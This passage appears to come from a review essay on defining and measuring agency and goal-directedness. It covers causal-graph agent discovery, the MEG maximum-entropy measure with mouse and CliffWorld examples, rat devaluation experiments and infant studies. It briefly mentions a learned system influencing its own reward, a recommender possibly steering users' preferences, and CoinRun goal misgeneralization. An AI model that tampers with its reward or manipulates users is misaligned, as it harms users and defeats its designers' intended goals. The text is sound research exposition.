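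In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out a problem with one apparently reasonable graph of this system, which treats the critic as the only agent. In that graph, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's advice to the critic's utility, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence them, even though it learns to do so.

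The procedure finds two agents in this system. The critic changes its policy if actions affect the world differently, but the actor doesn't as long as the critic's policy stays fixed, because it responds only to the critic's output. So neither part alone chooses actions to get reward, but together they do. A graph with fewer variables shows a single agent that tries to influence the state and the reward, which is also accurate.

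### Two cases in which the method errs

The procedure can give wrong answers when agents' decisions and utilities don't form separate groups. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer from what the person does. The two share a utility, and terminal edges connect this utility to all their decisions, so the procedure treats them as one agent.

It can also miss an agent that benefits from its choices only through someone else's response. Kenton and colleagues describe this case abstractly, but a manager and a salesperson would be an example. Each month, the manager decides which products earn the salesperson a bonus, paid from another department's budget. The salesperson decides which products to push before seeing that month's list. The manager's choice directly affects only the salesperson's pay, while the salesperson's choice also affects the manager's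 sales figures.

Over time, the salesperson learns which products tend to earn a bonus, so the manager can use bonuses to steer sales. But the procedure holds the salesperson's policy fixed while it tests the manager's, so bonuses have no effect on the manager's figures during the test. The procedure therefore labels the manager's decision as chance. The theorem's assumptions exclude this kind of influence, and Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents that learn to use such influence.

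### The choice of variables

The labels also depend on which variables the modeler includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it instead leaves out correctness, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is the utility.

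These results are consistent with one another. In all three graphs, someone makes the thermometer for a purpose, and the graphs differ only in where the decision and the purpose appear. Kenton expects that the level of detail usually won't affect whether the method finds an agent at all, but he has no proof of this.

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency is always relative to a frame. A frame includes a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal and what counts as adaptation. They consider these choices arbitrary, and claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective and not of the system.

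The choice of variables seems less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest. Once the variables are fixed, experiments determine whether a policy responds to a change. When two lists of variables lead to different conclusions about whether a system is an agent, one can often explain why. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, describes a Mr Jones who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he is no longer an agent in a graph that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he can still walk around his garden, and he could count as an agent in a graph that included his walks. As with Powers's test, though, researchers cannot find a goal among variables they did not think to include.

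### What makes a variable a mechanism

The distinction between mechanisms and object-level variables is a greater weakness. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, so whether their procedure finds an agent can depend on how the modeler labels the variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves toward it. An ordinary causal graph can include the cheese's location, the mouse's movement and the mouse's success. A second graph can have the same causal structure but label some of its variables as mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent only in the second graph. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the label by using ordinary causal graphs and measuring how well a goal predicts the system's choices.

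Everitt answers that the distinction between mechanisms and object-level variables arises naturally when a situation repeats. An appendix to the paper describes a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first round and how much it won. If we leave the events of the first round out of the graph and treat the odds as the same variable in both rounds, the graph has an arrow from the odds to the policy. On this view, mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next, while object-level variables take new values in each round. For example, the cheese's location today is an object-level variable, and how often it is on the right is a mechanism.

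This works well for mice in repeated trials, but less well for decisions people make only once, such as whether to emigrate. It also requires choosing how long a round is. If a round is a day, watering the lawn this morning is an event and the gardener's habits are a policy, but if it is a generation, those habits are among the events and the policy that adapts belongs to evolution.

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, raised a related problem in the discussion of the online summary. To apply the definition to a physical system, we have to know what counts as a policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents, rather than how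 to identify them. Everitt replied that the reflex and the ant both inherit their agency from evolution. He hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without evolving again, as humans can, but said his thoughts on this were half-developed.

### Degrees of adaptation

The original definition classifies a system as either an agent or not. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by several of the same researchers, suggests measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. With these measures, we can describe how a thermostat differs from a human without deciding whether the thermostat's designers are part of the system.

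*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) adopts the causal definition and divides it into three abilities: acting toward an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. A thermostat has the first in a simple form but lacks the other two, so it is not an agent under this definition. A robotic gripper has all three if it can adjust its grasp after a finger becomes less responsive. The objective can come from someone else, so the definition requires autonomy only in choosing means.

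The two proposals rank language models very differently. MacDermott and colleagues place them at the highest of four levels that Dennett distinguished, because they can learn from others, including through instructions. Miehling and colleagues treat adjusting to context without changing internal parameters as the lowest of three levels of adaptation. They also hold that language models represent only correlations between prompts and responses, not the effects of actions. The disagreement about adaptation is mostly about what to measure. A model can adapt as soon as it reads about a change, but that adaptation may not last beyond the conversation.

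Other researchers define agents by what is inside them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires an agent to have a *policy generator*, a component that works out courses of action from its goals, observations and memory. This excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps other software in a specified state, for example by restarting it after a crash, because an operator, like the thermostat, corrects errors by a fixed rule. The programmers would have written a different rule if the operator's actions had other effects, but they are not part of the operator. The definition therefore avoids the problem of history, though applying it requires access to the system's design.

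*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticizes approaches that describe agents from the outside, including that of Kenton and colleagues, because predicting what a system does is different from explaining what initiates its actions. The criticism is only partly fair to the causal definition, which relies on interventions and not just on prediction. But the definition doesn't distinguish a mouse that thinks about the ice from one that has gradually formed a habit, as long as both change their policies.

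A system's behavior may still reveal something about its internal workings. According to a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, a system needs a causal model of its environment to cope reliably with a wide range of changes.

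## Measuring how well a goal predicts a system's choices

MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance a hypothesized goal predicts a system's choices. It quantifies Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing when it helps to predict behavior.

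Their running example is another mouse. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before choosing a side. There is no ice this time, so the mouse always ends up on the side it chose. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. MEG measures how strongly this behavior supports the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese.

### From a goal to a prediction

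The goal of getting cheese doesn't by itself predict how often the mouse will succeed, because that also depends on how competent the mouse is. If we assumed perfect competence, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of success:

1. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
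2. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the score of an observer who treats all the options as equally likely.

The first step uses the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The *entropy* of a policy measures how random it is, from zero when the choice is certain to a maximum when all options are equally likely. If a mouse in a four-armed maze enters the only arm with cheese 70% of the time, the most random policy with that success rate enters each of the other arms 10% of the time. Any other split would imply a preference among the empty arms that the goal of getting cheese doesn't explain. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, from game theory. If an opponent can choose the true probabilities from all those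 that fit the known facts, a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty for bad predictions by choosing the most random of them.

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the calculation uses *causal entropy*, which counts the randomness in each choice given what the system knows at that moment, but not the randomness of the world. A model that maximized both kinds of randomness would tend to predict that a mouse choosing between ice and dry floor takes the ice, only because slipping makes its path harder to predict.

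In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π′(*D* | pa<sub>*D*</sub>) − log(1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the policies from the first step, and the sum runs over the system's decisions *D*. For each decision, pa<sub>*D*</sub> is what the system observes before deciding, and *n*<sub>*D*</sub> is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. The logarithms are natural.

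Let *U* be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The 80% mouse then has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each candidate predictor assigns a fixed probability to the mouse going to the cheese, and the table shows how well a few of them predict its choices.

| Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Average log probability of what the mouse does | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
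| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 100% | −∞ | −∞ |

The best predictor assigns success a probability of 80%, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

One can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the 80% mouse goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that record is about 7 times as probable under the best predictor as under coin tossing. For a mouse that never misses, a record of ten out of ten is 1,024 times as probable under the best predictor as under coin tossing.

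### Scale, sign and size

Utility has no natural unit, so doubling all the utilities shouldn't change a measure of goal-directedness. Earlier methods can fail this test, including the one MEG derives from, Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers sometimes insert their own utility function into Ziebart's formula, which makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. With utilities of +1 and −1, the formula predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 88% of the time. Doubling them to +2 and −2 changes only the units, but it raises the prediction to 98%, which is worse than a coin toss for the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

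Doubling every utility doesn't change the MEG score, because MEG uses policies at every level of average utility. The most random policy with an average utility of 0.6 on the original scale is also the most random one with an average of 1.2 on the doubled scale, so the set of predictors is the same. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the score either.

The same reasoning applies to multiplying the utilities by −1, which turns seeking cheese into avoiding it. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and that a mouse that reliably avoids cheese must be responding to it. They add that anyone who objects can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. Using negative scores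 seems better for predicting what the mouse will do next.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines a related measure that is 1 for full goal-directedness, 0 for random performance and negative for anything worse than random. It compares a system's performance with what the system could have achieved by making full use of its abilities, so a clumsy system that does its best can still score 1. MEG doesn't adjust for ability, so a clumsy mouse and a half-hearted one get the same score if they succeed equally often.

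A system's MEG is always at least 0, because the completely random policy is one of the predictors and does no better than chance. It is at most the sum of log *n*<sub>*D*</sub> over all the decisions. This maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 13.9 for ten choices among four options each. A long task can therefore produce a much higher score than a short one, even if the system is no more reliable at each step.

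A system reaches the maximum only if it follows the single best policy for its goal, or the single worst one. Suppose the four-armed maze has cheddar in one arm, brie in another and nothing in the other two. For the goal of getting any cheese, the best predictor divides its probability between the two arms with cheese.

| What the mouse does | MEG for any cheese | MEG for cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 0.69 | 1.39 |
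| Takes each cheese half the time | 0.69 | 0.14 |

Both mice always get cheese, but two of the four arms contain it, so their success is weaker evidence that cheese is their goal than it would be if only one arm did. If all four arms had cheese, every mouse would score 0 for the goal of getting it.

### Causal influence and intermediate goals

A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes tomorrow's weather, all its policies achieve the same average utility for sunshine. The most random of these policies chooses every option equally often, so it predicts the mouse's choices no better than chance. A mouse that happened to go left before every sunny day would therefore still score 0 for the goal of sunshine.

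Observers often suspect that a system has a goal without knowing exactly what it is. They might suspect, for example, that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of *target variables* and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent.

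This extended measure has a useful consequence for means and ends. Let *T* be a target, and let *S* be a set of variables that lies between the decisions and *T*, so that anyone who knows *S* learns nothing more about *T* from the decisions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that

MEG<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ MEG<sub>*S*</sub>.

This is because any utility function of *T* can be converted into a utility function of *S* by giving each value of *S* the average utility that it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction that follows from a goal about *T* also follows from a goal about *S*. Other goals about *S* may predict even better. If tomorrow's variables capture everything through which a system's decisions affect next week, then a system that steers toward some state of the world next week must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, and an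 observer can find the evidence without waiting a week.

The condition on *S* is easy to overlook. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese and ends up on the left or the right equally often. If *S* is only the mouse's final position, the mouse scores 0 for every goal that concerns its position alone. This *S* doesn't satisfy the condition, because whether the mouse gets the cheese also depends on where the cheese is. If *S* also includes the cheese's location, the score rises to the full 0.69.

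The theorem also means that MEG can't distinguish an end from a means to it. On the icy floor, where the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that always chooses right scores 0.69 both for getting the cheese and for reaching the right-hand square. The test for terminal edges does distinguish them.

### Calculating the score

Trying every level of success would be impractical, but there is a shortcut for a large class of problems called *Markov decision processes*, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the system's action. MacDermott and colleagues show that in these problems, the most random policy for each average utility chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is roughly the utility expected after that action. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, for large positive values it nearly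 always chooses the best action, and for large negative values it nearly always chooses the worst.

The task is then to find one number. The algorithm starts with some β, works backward from the last step to calculate *Q*, and compares the resulting model with the real system. If the system achieves more utility than the model, β goes up, and if it achieves less, β goes down. For the 80% mouse, a model with β = 0 has an average utility of 0, which is below the mouse's 0.6, so β must rise. At β = 1 the model's average is 0.76, which is too high. The two agree at β = 0.69, where the model also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. There is no risk of getting stuck at a merely local optimum. (For a system that plays perfectly, β keeps growing and the score approaches its limit without reaching it.)

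If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can be used to represent it. The algorithm adjusts the network along with β. Roughly, it raises the utility of states that the system visits more often than the model does and lowers the utility of those it visits less often. This search can stop before finding the best fit, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

Neither version needs a causal graph, but both require running other policies in the same environment. A recording of the system's behavior isn't enough, because it doesn't show what a more random or more competent system would have achieved. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the calculation may be impractical in large environments.

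### The CliffWorld experiments

The test environment for both algorithms was CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but the squares between those corners are a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind blows the system one square above where its move would have taken it. It receives +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

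In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from the corner along the top row and down the last column, and calculated the best policy for each goal size. They scored each policy for the actual reward ("known utility") and for whatever utility function of the states a small neural network could find ("unknown utility"). The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs.

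| Length of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score falls by more than half as the goal grows to three squares. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to, as with the maze that has cheese in two arms. The score rises slightly at four squares, but the paper describes a steady decrease and doesn't explain the rise.

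The unknown-utility score stays near 34 because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares instead of using the whole goal region. It therefore also does very well on the narrower goal of reaching only those squares. Few policies do well on that goal, so success at it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness. Similarly, the mouse that always takes the cheddar scores 0.69 for cheese and 1.39 for cheddar. A high unknown-utility score may therefore reflect a narrower goal than the one the designer set.

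With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is 34.3, lower than the known-utility score of 37.8. A complete search over utility functions would include the actual reward, so it could not give a score below 37.8. The lower bound can therefore be this loose even on a grid of 40 squares.

The other experiment used policies that make a random move with probability ε and otherwise the best one.

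| Probability of a random move (ε) | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores drop toward 0 as the moves become more random, as they should, but at very different rates. With only one random move in ten, the known-utility score is 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the best policy with a single goal square. It would be odd to conclude that an occasional random move removes most of a system's goal-directedness.

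MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the size of this drop. It is probably this large because MEG models an imperfect agent as making fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more utility, while these policies err just as often at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. The model needs a low β to account for the mistakes near the cliff, but it then predicts far too much wandering on the safe squares. The neural network can fit the policies better by learning a utility function in which mistakes near the cliff lose less utility. Orseau and colleagues' model, which assumes that an agent errs with the same probability everywhere, would fit these policies almost exactly. So a low score for a known goal may mean that the system makes its mistakes in places the model doesn't predict, and one should check this before concluding that the system isn't pursuing the goal.

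### Which variables to include

MacDermott and colleagues regard the choice of variables as a major limitation. If the targets include a system's own outputs, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Shah makes the same point about utility functions over outputs. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would be uninformative. They address the problem by leaving the system's actions out of the targets, whereas Orseau and colleagues give complicated goals less weight.

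Leaving out the actions works only if the remaining variables don't simply record them. A robot that twitches in a fixed pattern gets the maximum score for its twitches. If each twitch leaves a different scratch on the floor, using the scratches instead of the twitches gives the same score.

Leaving out too many variables causes the opposite error. A taxi driver who takes half the passengers to the station and half to the airport scores 0 for every goal about destinations alone. If the target variables also include what each passenger asked for, the driver gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that receive their goal as an instruction. They conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals in the chosen variables, and that the system may still have goals.

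MEG also depends on what the model specifies as the system's observation. Suppose the 80% mouse can't see the cheese and follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. If the observation is the cheese's true location, the mouse's MEG is 0.19. If the observation is the smell, the mouse always makes the best choice given what it observes, and its MEG is 0.69. Its behavior is the same in both models, but we attribute its errors to its motivation in the first and to its sense of smell in the second. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's sense of smell can't tell which model is right.

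### Which situations occur

MEG averages over the situations the system actually encounters. On the icy floor, the mouse that simply turns right gets the same 0.69 for cheese as the mouse that wants the cheese. MEG doesn't test whether either mouse would turn left if the cheese moved.

The measure does better when the situation already varies. If the cheese is equally often on either side and the mouse can see it, a mouse that turns right out of habit scores 0 for getting cheese and 0.69 for being on the right. An experimenter can therefore account for counterfactual robustness by deliberately varying the circumstances and scoring the system over all the resulting situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar, calculating MEG on behavior after interventions, but leave it to future work.

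Someone would still have to decide how often each situation should occur. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese unless a red light is on, in which case it always goes the other way. If the light is on in 1% of trials, the mouse scores 0.64 for cheese, close to the maximum. If the light is on in half of them, the mouse scores 0, even though its policy is the same. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move may also receive very different scores, because that move can lead them to different parts of the environment.

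More data from the same situations wouldn't solve this, as the medical AI with two treatments showed. Bellot and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if an agent learns that part of its environment has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any of the agent's options. Records from several environments do narrow the possibilities.

MacDermott and colleagues hope that looking inside a system will eventually help researchers find out directly which variables its goal concerns. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are skeptical. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no distinctive form inside a network, because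 too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is limited evidence for this, because networks that sort points into two groups hardly have goals, and a program that fails on raw weights might still succeed on a network's activity. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, recovered the approximate location of the goal from a language model's activity as it moved through a grid.

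### Rajcic and Søgaard's cases

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly dispute the idea that goal-directedness is an objective quantity. They argue that a score such as MEG describes only how well a formal model fits a system, although they accept that such scores can be useful. They are right that the score depends on the model, as the example of the mouse's nose shows, but this doesn't make it subjective. A car's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the road or to another car, yet two people who agree on the reference point will get the same reading. Likewise, two observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the situations will calculate the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard support their argument with several versions of the mouse example, some much stronger than others.

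In one version of the example, the mouse's grid contains no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuit, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. This misreads MEG, which gives every policy a score of 0 in that case. They concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviors are equally directed at the cheese. The scores are equal, but MEG measures how much evidence behavior provides for a goal, not how a policy ranks against the alternatives, so a score of 0 means the mouse's behavior provides no evidence that it is pursuing cheese.

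The example does expose a real gap, but a different one. A mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid may well want cheese, but it scores 0. This is Scheffler's problem about people who searched for the philosopher's stone. In the mouse's case, putting cheese in the grid on some trials easily solves the problem.

Another version replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. All policies end in the black hole and have the same average utility, so the most random policy is a coin toss and the score is 0. The theorem says that a system scores 0 for whatever it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether it applies here depends on how we draw the graph, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states, but the score is 0 with or without an arrow from the choice to the outcome. If the mouse prefers to fall in later rather than sooner,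 its choices may matter, but then we are measuring a different goal.

A more serious problem arises when two mice can both smell the cheese, decide at the same moment, and observe each other's decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal graph then contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. If the mice compete, their reasoning can also become circular. When one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

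We can avoid the loop. Mice that decide at the same moment can't see each other's decisions, and if each responds to the other's *previous* move, all the arrows run forward in time. To score one mouse, we can treat the other mouse's policy as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. We can observe how the other mouse plays, so we don't have to work out how perfectly rational mice would play. But the score then holds only for that opponent, and to calculate it, we need to know how the opponent responds to moves that the first mouse rarely makes. The score also doesn't account for the possibility that the opponent will change its policy after seeing through a bluff.

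So the objection succeeds against MEG as it stands, but doesn't show that measuring goals in a group is impossible. MEG's diagrams are the single-agent form of *causal games*, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* explains, and these games can represent several agents. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle of maximum causal entropy to large populations whose members each respond to the population as a whole. It infers what the members find rewarding, not how goal-directed they are, and averaging over a large population is of little help with two mice. Still, it shows that the principle can sometimes be applied when agents influence one another.

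The best objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later, and whether buffalo cheese would satisfy it. They doubt there is a general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition.

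MEG can distinguish two candidate goals when they lead to different behavior. For example, a mouse that takes cheddar and brie equally often scores 0.69 for cheese but only 0.14 for cheddar. When the goals lead to the same behavior, MEG is biased toward the more detailed one. Adding target variables can never lower the score, because every utility function of the old variables is still available. "Cheddar on a weekday" therefore scores at least as high as "cheddar", and MEG has no penalty for complicated goals to offset this.

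However, each question that Rajcic and Søgaard raise describes an experiment someone could do with a mouse. If two goals would lead to the same behavior in every possible environment, Amin and Singh call them behaviorally equivalent, and an observer can ignore the difference without predicting the mouse's behavior any less well. If the goals would lead to different behavior in some environment, the observer has to find and create that environment to tell them apart. A mouse that always enters the arm with the cheddar may want cheddar or may just like that arm, and it will score 1.39 for both goals until someone moves the cheddar.

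## Experiments that change the situation and watch the behavior

To test whether an animal is acting to get food, an experimenter can move the food or make the animal dislike it. Psychologists call the second method *outcome devaluation*. They have used it for more than forty years to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit.

### Rats and levers

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. On other days, the rats received a second type of food whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food, by making the rats ill after they ate it, and gave the control group an aversion to the free food. All the rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. The experimental group pressed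 less than the control group. A second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session, gave the same result.

The control group had also learned to dislike a food, and later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The lever produced nothing during the test. If it had still delivered food, the rats could have stopped pressing just because each press now led to something unpleasant. Without the food, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes them ill.

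A gentler method is to let the animal fill up beforehand. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes before a test to drink either the flavor of a nutritional drink they had earned in training or a different flavor. Each mouse was tested after each flavor. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had earned than after drinking the other one. They drank similar amounts of both, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

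*Contingency degradation* leaves the food attractive but makes the lever irrelevant. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise. The experimenter then starts to deliver free pellets in 10% of the seconds without a press. Pressing no longer raises the chance of a pellet, so a rat that presses to get food should stop. Free food also reduces pressing in Powers's model, but because the animal already has as much as it wants. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by giving another group the same total amount of food, but only for pressing.

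| | Outcome devaluation | Contingency degradation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | What the food is worth to the rat | What pressing does |
| What stays the same | What the rat has learned about pressing | What the food is worth to the rat |
| A rat that presses to get food | Presses less | Presses less |
| A rat that presses out of habit | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing, at least for a while |

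*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) sets out the usual criterion, that behavior is goal-directed if it responds to these kinds of change. Contingency degradation weakens the link between pressing the lever and the outcome, as very slippery ice did for the mouse's choice of direction in the causal definition of agents. Devaluation differs from all four kinds of change in the walker example because it changes the animal, not its surroundings. It tests the other half of counterfactual robustness, that a system should stop making the effort when it no longer wants the outcome.

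### When pressing becomes a habit

Adams also found that the result depends on the length of training. After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food, but after much longer training they press as before. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of studies that replicated this. Psychologists call such pressing a habit, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes as behavior the animal performs automatically, without having the goal in mind. An observer who saw only the training sessions could not tell when the change took place, since the rat presses the same lever and eats the same food throughout.

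An overtrained rat resembles a frozen policy, although the rat can still learn. There is some evidence that habits depend on a separate mechanism. When experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, animals remain sensitive to devaluation.

Long training doesn't always produce a habit, however. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed one lever for alcohol. Even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed it less, as a group, if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar water. Some rats became more sensitive to what they had just drunk, some became less sensitive and some didn't change. The evidence that long training produces habits is weaker still in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits by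 overtraining.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters can also mistake goal-directed behavior for habit. If someone still wants a snack after the experimenter has tried to devalue it, they have a good reason to keep working for it, but the experimenter would record this as a habit. The obvious safeguard is to offer the snack and see whether the person takes it.

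### Infants who expect the direct path

In the rat experiments, scientists infer a goal by changing the circumstances. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether one-year-olds can make a similar inference. The infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a small ball jumped over a barrier to reach a large ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed the small ball either jumping as before or going straight across.

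Infants generally look longer at what is new to them, but these infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had understood the goal and were surprised that the ball took a detour for no reason. A control group had watched the same jumps with the barrier behind the small ball, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked equally long at both paths.

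The smaller ball reaches the large ball by either path, so its arrival doesn't help us interpret its behavior. We need to see whether it stops jumping when it no longer has to. Removing an obstacle can therefore reveal something that adding one doesn't, because a ball that always jumps would clear a new barrier as well as one that jumps only when necessary.

Gergely and colleagues at first took the result to mean that infants adopt Dennett's intentional stance. Gergely and Csibra later accepted that infants might connect only an action, a goal and an obstacle, without attributing beliefs or desires. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) reviews this debate and the experiments that followed. In one, infants aged six and a half months attributed a goal to a moving box that had detoured both left and right, though infants of that age in an earlier study had not attributed a goal to a box. The difference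 suggests that infants are sensitive to what philosophers call plasticity. In another, a person reached over a barrier for a ball but failed to grasp it. Infants aged 10 and 12 months still expected a direct reach once the barrier was gone, while 8-month-olds did so only if the person had succeeded earlier. The older infants could apparently recognize a goal that nobody had reached, the kind of case Scheffler raised as a difficulty for theories of purpose.

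Wik combined 15 papers covering 1,020 infants. In the 36 conditions where the agent first acted efficiently, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. The 17 control conditions showed no effect. Wik also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller.

A skeptic could object that infants stare at jumps over nothing only because such jumps are rare. *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?* (Scott and Baillargeon, 2013) addressed this objection by using only ordinary actions. In the study, 48 infants aged 16 months watched a woman choose between two toys on sliding supports. She could get one toy by pulling its support and picking it up, but to get the other she would also have to lift a transparent cover.

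When the toys were identical pigs, infants looked for 19.7 seconds on average if a woman reached for the covered pig and 13.7 seconds if she reached for the easier one. They expected her to take the pig that was easier for her to reach, even when it was harder for them. In another condition, she had always chosen an apple over a pig, and the apple was now under the cover. Infants then looked longer when she reached for the pig (18.1 seconds, against 13.1 for the apple). This condition is the most informative because it shows that infants expect people to make an extra effort for something they prefer.

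### The coin at the end of the level

AI researchers met the same problem when they trained programs to play games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ignored it and ran on to the end. Training had rewarded getting the coin and getting to the end equally, and moving the coin separated the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

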